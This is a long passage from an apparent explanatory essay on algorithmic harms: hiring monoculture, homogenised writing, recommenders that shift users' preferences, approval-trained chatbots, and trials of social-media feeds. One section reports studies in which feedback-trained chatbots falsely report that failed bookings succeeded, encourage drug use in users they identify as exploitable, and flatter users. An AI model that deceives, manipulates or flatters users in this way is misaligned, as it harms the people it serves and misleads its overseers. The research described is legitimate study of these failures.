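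|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever its rival does, but, as in Braess's paradox, both are worse off when both use it. The chance that either hires her falls from 88% to 85%. If the firms used separate recruiters, the one that chose second would get a fresh assessment of anyone the first had overlooked, but a shared program gives it the same assessment again.

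Applicants face the different risk of being rejected everywhere by the same model. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). If three employers each reject half their applicants independently, one applicant in eight is rejected by all three. If they use the same model and cut-off, all three reject the same half. The number of jobs is the same in both cases, but with a shared model the rejections fall repeatedly on the same people, who may never learn that one model produced them all.

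Real hiring seems to fall somewhere between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with computer games. Among people who made four applications, 10% were rejected every time. Chance alone can produce this, since about 10% would fail four times in a row if each employer independently rejected 56% of applicants. The study therefore compares the real rate with the rate at which the same firms would all reject randomly chosen applicants. It found that people rarely applied to different employers that used exactly the same model. But applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so different models often scored them on the same results.

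Later theoretical work is less pessimistic about the total harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites work in which monoculture hurts firms but benefits the average applicant. A good average can still hide large losses for a few people, such as applicants whom every employer rejects for the same mistaken reason.

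### Language models and more uniform writing

When millions of people ask the same few language models for help, their writing may become more alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and found that the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study set too low a bar for calling answers similar. Answers to the same request share some words and subject matter even when they express different ideas, so a fairer test uses such answers as the baseline. Some excess similarity remained under this test. But the original study had no human answers to compare with, and people might also repeat common metaphors, such as time as a river or a thief.

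*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) studied 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Changing the prompts and settings did not remove the gap.

These results concern text that models write by themselves. The clearest finding about people who write with a model's help comes from experiments with short stories, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises. When writers received ideas from a model, readers rated their stories as more creative individually, but the stories resembled one another more. A writer can therefore benefit while readers as a whole get less variety, and she cannot see this from her own story. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites further evidence that assistance can push writers towards the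 opinions a model tends to express, and culturally distinctive writing towards more common styles.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models and their users could form a feedback loop. Models learn the most common patterns in human text, people absorb those patterns from the models, and later models learn from what people then write. Experiments support part of this loop by showing that models trained repeatedly on model-written text lose rare words and ideas, an effect called model collapse. There is much less evidence that people keep thinking more alike after they stop using the models. A student who accepts a suggested sentence has written something less distinctive, but may still hold the same opinions as before.

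### Whether human institutions do the same

Long before they had software, police found crime where they patrolled, and loan officers charged high interest to people they distrusted. Newspapers and schoolbooks also made people's language more uniform. If human institutions produce equally strong feedback loops, replacing an algorithm with a person would not help.

Semsar and colleagues tested this for policing by simulating 300 days in Baltimore. They compared predictive software with ordinary hotspot policing, which uses simple statistics to send officers where crime has been high. Both methods developed bias through feedback, so the loop seems to come mainly from using police records to direct police, with or without a learning algorithm. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some cases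 it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what the Oakland simulation had found.

The case that algorithms add to the harm of human prejudice is stronger for monoculture, where many employers use the same model. A hundred prejudiced recruiters may all reject the same applicant, but their moods and blind spots differ, so one of them may give her a chance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning monoculture only by analogy with farming, and compares it with the inconsistent human judgment it replaces. An applicant who gets a job because one recruiter was careless has benefited from an error, and a better model might have led to her being hired on merit.

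Better evidence would come from comparing institutions with and without the software. For policing, researchers could assign whole districts to either predictive software or ordinary hotspot methods for several years, so that each district built up its own records. They would need to compare patrols with surveys of victims, because patrols affect the police records used to make predictions, and Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to police in 2022. For hiring, researchers could measure whether more people were rejected everywhere they applied after employers adopted the same vendor, allowing for chance and for changes in the number of jobs. For writing, they could compare people who used a language model with people who all used the same search engine or textbook, then ask both groups to write something new without help.

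## Whether a system that ignores its effects is safer than one that predicts them

Narrow algorithms are often criticized for ignoring how their outputs affect people, but a system that predicts those effects would not necessarily do less harm. Anyone who can predict how people will react can exploit them as well as protect them, and which of these an algorithm does depends on what its score rewards.

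### One recommender in three versions

Suppose a news app shows a reader one article a day for 30 days, and its score is the number of articles she clicks on. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening article and a 20% chance of clicking on one about a conspiracy theory. But after ten conspiracy articles, she starts to believe them, and her chance of clicking on another rises to 90%. This is a preference shift, a change that a system causes in what its user wants.

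The app could come in three versions. The myopic version predicts only whether she will click on today's article. The planning version also predicts how the articles will change her, and picks the series that brings the most clicks over the month. The welfare version makes the same predictions, but its score includes a large penalty for turning her into someone she would not want to be.

| Version | What it shows her | Expected clicks | The reader after 30 days |
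|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 30 gardening articles | 15 | Unchanged |
| Planning | 30 conspiracy articles | 2 + 18 = 20 | Believes the theories |
| Welfare | 30 gardening articles | 15 | Unchanged |

Both the myopic and the planning version satisfy P1, the premise that an algorithm picks its outputs by a score defined on its task alone. Only the planning version harms the reader, and it can do so because it predicts its effects accurately. The myopic version doesn't harm her because doing so would raise its score only after ten days of few clicks, and it optimizes for immediate clicks.

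Changing her brings the app more clicks only if it maximizes clicks over a long enough period. Over 17 days, conspiracy articles would bring 8.3 clicks and gardening articles 8.5. Over 18 days, conspiracy articles would bring 9.2 and gardening articles 9.

But myopia does not always protect her. If she had clicked on conspiracy articles 55% of the time from the start, the myopic version would have shown her one every day. She would have ended up believing the theories without the app predicting that she would.

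### How a myopic system can learn to look ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that building only myopic systems, an apparent safeguard, is harder than it seems. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the way a system learns keeps the system from responding to it. The incentive to gain five extra clicks by changing the reader is hidden from the myopic version.

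A simple game can test whether a program responds to future rewards that its designers meant to keep out of its training. In each round, the program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round but lowers its reward by a full point in the next. A program trained only on its current reward should therefore always defect. If it cooperates, it has responded to the future reward.

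With ordinary training, the programs almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large groups, the programs often cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to have better results when the outer loop compared them, so the loop copied them.

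Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them, and left if they disliked it. With the outer loop, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users who stayed also changed more. A remedy that kept moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, worked in the game but not in the recommender. The researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, so it shows only that an outer loop can increase them.

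A company builds something like this outer loop when it tries many myopic recommenders on different groups of users and keeps whichever has the most engagement after three months. This complicates Arvind Narayanan's criticism that Meta relied on very short experiments, because longer experiments that still measured only engagement could favour recommenders that change what users want.

### User tampering and its penalties

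*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies systems that plan ahead by design. It defines user tampering as a recommender changing users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. Its test compares what a system learned with what the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect users' preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things, the system exploits user tampering.

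In their simulation, a recommender chose 30 political articles for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more attached to their own.

The recommender learned to treat left-wing users in three stages.

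1. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks but made the user more partisan.
3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

It learned the reverse for right-wing users, and it matched the tastes of centrists, whom it could not polarise. The extra stage added little engagement, since a cruder method that recommended at random for the first third and then stayed with the most successful source got about as much. Even so, repeated training kept leading to the polarising strategy.

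*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared simulated recommenders much like the three versions of the news app. The safeguard penalized preference shifts by scoring each recommendation partly on users' original preferences and partly on the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items. The table gives each recommender's total engagement, first as users actually responded and then as they would have rated the same items under each of the other two sets of preferences.

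| Recommender | Users' actual preferences | Their original preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender had the highest engagement, but its choices were worthless by users' original preferences. The myopic recommender also shifted those preferences, though less. With the penalty, engagement was about 30% lower, and the items suited users' original tastes far better. That improvement is partly to be expected, because the penalty uses the same measures as the table.

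A real company cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender on a model of users inferred from records of what users saw and chose. It scored 15.5 on the three measures combined, nearly as high as the 16.1 for the recommender with full access. Manipulation was advantageous in the simulation, however, because users with certain preferences were more predictable and so easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence happens in practice.

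### Whose preferences count when preferences change

The penalty treats a person's original or undisturbed preferences as the standard, but people often change their minds for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should aim for when it can change the preferences people use to judge it.

One paper gives an example in which an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first step at −100, but once converted he would rate each further step at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them and looks more than two steps ahead, its best plan is to convert him. The paper also proves a more general result for a person whose preferences can change permanently. If the long-run average rating is higher after the change than the system could achieve without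 it, changing the person becomes the best plan once the system looks far enough ahead.

The numbers alone are not enough to tell whether a change is welcome. Bob's story sounds like manipulation, but the same numbers could apply to a man who hates exercise until a fitness app gets him to enjoy it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find flaws in all of them. A system that follows a person's original preferences may prevent him from changing. A therapy chatbot that did so could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that its user would otherwise have come to question. Such a system can also help a person achieve something he ends up hating, such as a career as a poet. If the system follows only his final preferences, it can do better by changing them into ones that are easy to satisfy. Using the preferences he would have developed without the system avoids some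 of these problems, but then the system cannot help him develop better ones.

One approach is to make the system myopic, so that it considers only the immediate effects of its actions. This fails with clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust later. A system that looked further ahead would avoid it. The most cautious goal allows the system to act only in ways that the person would prefer to its doing nothing, under every set of preferences he might have, which in Bob's case means that the system does nothing.

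The welfare version of the news app therefore needs good predictions and somebody to decide which changes in the reader would be bad for her. No formula has settled that question, but Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another in acceptable ways without having settled it.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

The problem is more direct with chatbots. When developers train a chatbot on approval, the person rating an answer has just read it, so the answer can influence its own rating. Carroll and colleagues compare this training to following a person's final preferences.

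In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a flight-booking tool failed, a model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because simulated users disliked hearing about errors. In conversations modelled on therapy, a model learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user would reward it for doing so.

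At first all the simulated users gave such exploitable ratings, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share to 2% in the therapy conversations. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their messages and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It behaved well with the other 98%, and it scored about the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language.

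The usual safeguards did not work reliably. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Removing harmful conversations from the data stopped the false reports about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

The chatbots did not need long-term planning to learn to manipulate users, because manipulation was rewarded immediately. They were close to myopic, since their conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens.

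Some evidence comes from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that developers trained to earn "love" reactions. People often send one as they leave a conversation, and the share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. More seriously, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations with the chatbot Claude received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they could weaken users' control over their own beliefs or actions.

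### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

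According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

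OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". In de Zwart's terms, the sycophancy was not wholly unanticipated, since staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A forum post, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

That diagnosis fits a myopic system. Taking a longer view would help if users later regretted the flattery and the company measured their regret. It could make things worse if the flattery had changed users, because they might then sincerely prefer a chatbot that always agreed. OpenAI's other remedies, which do not depend on users' ratings, were promises to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users liked the model.

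### What the 2026 measurements add

Later research has questioned whether people's ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. Scores on a test of social flattery rose by 27 to 35 percentage points between the raw model and the end of this imitation stage. Preference training then increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

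These results weaken the claim that approval training creates sycophancy, at least in these models. They do not rule out approval training as a cause, because developers often take example answers from existing models, some of which may have learned to flatter from earlier ratings.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratings themselves. In three collections, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a collection designed to capture diverse values in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

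A weak preference among raters can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. Under a common form of preference training, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and agreement earns 0.2 more reward than disagreement. After training, it will agree 55% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 0.1.

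*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification and proposes to prevent it by making the smallest change to the trained model that keeps agreement with the user from rising. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that agreement increases if, among the answers the model already tends to give, those that endorse the user's view also tend to earn more reward.

Models can become more sycophantic when they know more about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points. A chatbot could have used the profile to correct the user tactfully, but the models more often used it to agree with her. The overall level of sycophancy is also high. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models which found that,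 in 48% of moral conflicts, they supported whichever side the user took.

### The case for narrow systems

If a planning system with the wrong score is more dangerous than a myopic one, narrowness may be worth keeping. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers could provide advanced AI as many separate services rather than as a single agent pursuing its own goals across the world. Each service would have a definite task and limits on its time and resources. A translation service might need broad knowledge of human life, but its job would end when it delivered the translation.

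Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different limit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving probabilities for its answers. It would not pursue goals in the world. It could estimate whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, so that people could block the action.

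A Scientist AI might understand people as well as the planning version of the news app does, but it would be safer because its training would not reward it for changing them. Its designers would have to ensure this, since a system that scored better when its forecasts came true could raise its score by steering people. Krueger's ordinary programs almost never pursued a reward that was hidden from them in training, which modestly supports this approach.

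Limiting each system does not prevent the harm that many systems cause together. In the Braess example, a navigation app could make everyone's journey longer even if it had no model of its effects on traffic. An app that predicted those effects and counted everyone's time would do better.

Narrow services can also together act somewhat like a planning system. Suppose one service predicts which articles a reader will click on, another writes the headlines and a third decides when to notify her. Each optimises only its next output. If the company tries many combinations and keeps the one with the most engagement after a year, it may select one that has changed its readers. A safety review of each service separately would find three myopic systems and could easily miss the effect of the company's testing.

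## What experiments on social media feeds have found

Simulated users change however researchers programmed them to, so the argument about social harm needs evidence from real people. The best evidence concerns social media feeds. In trials with up to tens of thousands of users, researchers have turned feed algorithms off, reordered posts and paid people to stay off the platforms. The results seem to conflict at first, because some trials found that a feed changed people's feelings or opinions within weeks, while the largest found no measurable change in political attitudes.

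### Two selves sharing one session

Platforms usually assume that what people do shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

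In their model, an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of a session. Suppose a woman is watching short videos.

1. Each video appeals to her impulsive self with probability p. If it does, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop.
2. If it doesn't, her deliberate self decides whether to stay.
3. After each video, her deliberate self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further videos in that session are worth nothing to her.

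Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span". While she is still interested, a video is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W if she spent it on something else. She watches an average of 1/(1 − q) videos before she has had enough, and then another p/(1 − p) before her impulsive self lets her go. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

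average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Her deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects the session to be worth more than zero. The table shows what happens as p rises when q is 0.9, v is 2 and W is 1.

| p | Videos she wanted | Videos after she had had enough | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
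| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe how long a session lasts but not how much the user values it. As p rises to 0.9, sessions nearly double in length and lose nine-tenths of their value. When p passes about 0.91, the user expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

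Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the videos became more interesting, so that q rose to 0.95 while p stayed at 0, she would watch 20 videos and get a value of 20. A platform that measured only session length would see almost no difference between this session and the session of 19 videos that was worth 1.

A higher p does not always make her worse off either, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. A session is then worth the most, 11, when p is 0.5. As p rises further, sessions keep getting longer but are worth less.

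Engagement remains a fair guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much a user can lose under these conditions. If p never exceeds 0.1, every kind of video is worth between 1.95 and 2.05, and her best session is ten videos long, then she will lose at most about 1.2 of the roughly 10 points she could have had on a platform that maximises session length. If the videos were not about equally valuable, the platform might lengthen her sessions by showing her a long series of tutorials when one short video would have answered her question.

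The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is disputable, because someone who plans every evening may be glad afterwards that she gave in to an impulse. The model also does not show whether real feeds are more like chips or salad. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms find out by asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing the answers with how long they stayed.

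### Evidence on self-control

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use in the spring of 2020. The app also let some of them set daily time limits for themselves. People with perfect self-control would have no use for such limits, but those who had the option spent about 16% less time on social media, browsers and YouTube over twelve weeks, without being paid to cut down.

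The economists also paid some participants to use the same apps less for three weeks. These people cut their use by about 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than others did, which suggests that using them is partly a habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That is close to the share in the table's row for p = 0.8, where 4 of the 14 videos come after the viewer has had enough.

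The figure depends on the economists' assumptions about how habits form, and the data come from the first months of the pandemic, when people were using their phones in unusual ways. It also covers everything that keeps people on an app, including notifications and messages from friends, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the ranking of posts.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

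In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 to isolate the effect of its engagement ranking. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

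Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. The tweets selected by the ranking expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. The political tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

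Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets selected by the engagement ranking, by 0.06. But they wanted its political tweets less than the recent political tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.18. In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. For political content, then, the ranking raised engagement while giving people less of what they said they wanted. This supports P3, the premise that pushing a score up tends to harm what it omits, but only for part of the feed.

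Giving people what they say they want may not be good for society either. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than those Twitter had picked. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. There may have been few polite tweets from the other side to replace the removed ones, since there were only about twenty to choose from.

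Participants answered immediately after reading each tweet, so the study does not show whether their feelings lasted. They were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

### Turning the algorithm off in 2020

Around the 2020 American presidential election, Meta worked with academics on much longer trials involving Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Meta could not censor the findings, but it helped design the studies. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Wagner nevertheless called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

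*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. For three months, roughly half of them had a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one.

People spent less time on the platform when their feed was chronological. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change cut their time by about a fifth. Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer reports that the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

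On Facebook, the chronological feed, which showed the latest posts first, contained 43% fewer uncivil posts but 69% more material from untrustworthy sources than Facebook's ranked feed. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's political knowledge, in how far apart they were on political issues, or in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party.

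In a second trial, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These people saw less than half as much political news and knew less about current events afterwards, but they were no less polarised. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber idea in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). In a trial with 23,377 Facebook users, they cut content from politically like-minded people and pages by about a third. None of the study's eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

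The estimated effects on affective polarisation were all below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. Over the four decades to 2020, affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations, or a little under 0.03 a year. The trials could therefore have missed an effect equal to one year of that growth, but probably not one equal to three or four years of it.

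### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts. They ran a ten-day trial in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of the posts in people's ordinary feeds met this threshold.

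After three days without changes, the extension reordered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed of a randomly chosen half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. The next day, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

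Compared with people with unchanged feeds, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the national trend. The estimates are rough, since the first effect could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The two estimates were similar in size even though one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more. Adding hostile posts may have a greater effect than removing them, or the trial may have been too small to show how the effect depends on the amount.

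People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few of them guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. These findings complicate the common explanation that platforms promote hostility because it is profitable. But political posts of all kinds got more engagement than posts about other subjects, so a system that maximises engagement could still spread hostility by showing more politics.

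The trial shows that the mix of posts in a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's ranking has had this effect, because for both groups it compared a feed ranked by X with one the researchers had altered.

### Turning X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effect of the ranking itself. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 participants. Before the trial, about three-quarters of participants had used the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

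Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

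Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the content of the feeds. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11% and 27%. The algorithmic feed also contained a larger share of posts from political activists. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, so they would keep seeing those posts if they later turned the algorithm off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

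This could explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect. Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed reacted differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, and turning the algorithm on still had a different effect from turning it off, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

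It is also uncertain whether the move to the right was an unintended effect of an engagement score. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect if X ranked posts by engagement. But X may have had other aims, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects depend on the preferences of its owner, Elon Musk. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, before Musk bought the company, so his politics are less likely to be the whole explanation.

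### Why the results differ

The following table compares the trials that changed people's feeds and then surveyed their political attitudes.

| Trial | Political share of the feed | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook | 14% | Algorithm off for 3 months | No significant change in attitudes |
| Guess and colleagues, Instagram | 5% | Algorithm off for 3 months | No significant change in attitudes |
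| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 32% | Hostile posts moved for 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 47–50% | Algorithm on for 7 weeks | More conservative opinions, no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 47–50% | Algorithm off for 7 weeks | No significant change in opinions or polarisation |

The three trials in which researchers turned an algorithm off had similar results, but everyone in them had already used the algorithm, perhaps for years, and had chosen whom to follow partly from what it showed them. When people leave a platform entirely, they stop seeing those accounts too, and two experiments of this kind found some political effects. In 2018, people who gave up Facebook for a month scored lower on an index of political polarisation. However, the index included questions about the news they had seen, and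 their feelings towards the other party did not change significantly. In 2020, people who gave up Facebook for six weeks before the election reported somewhat less support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the standard of proof that the researchers had set in advance.

The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. On Instagram, only one post in twenty is political, so reordering the feed moves few political posts. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of the people they screened.

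Some attitudes are easier to change than others. An American who has voted Republican for thirty years is unlikely to stop because they used X for a summer, but may not have a firm opinion about a new criminal investigation. This fits what Gauthier and colleagues found: views on current events changed, while party loyalty and affective polarisation did not. It doesn't explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in affective polarisation after only a week. The most likely reason is that they targeted posts especially likely to affect it, whereas X's algorithm changes the amount of entertainment, news and politics at the same time.

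A chronological feed is an odd standard of comparison. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that without ranking, the feed fills with posts from the people who post most often and from every group a user has joined. A trial of this kind compares one imperfect way of choosing posts with another, so it cannot show what a well-designed ranking would do. On Facebook, the control group also did not have the usual algorithm for part of the trial, because after the election the company temporarily changed its ranking to show less news from untrustworthy sources.

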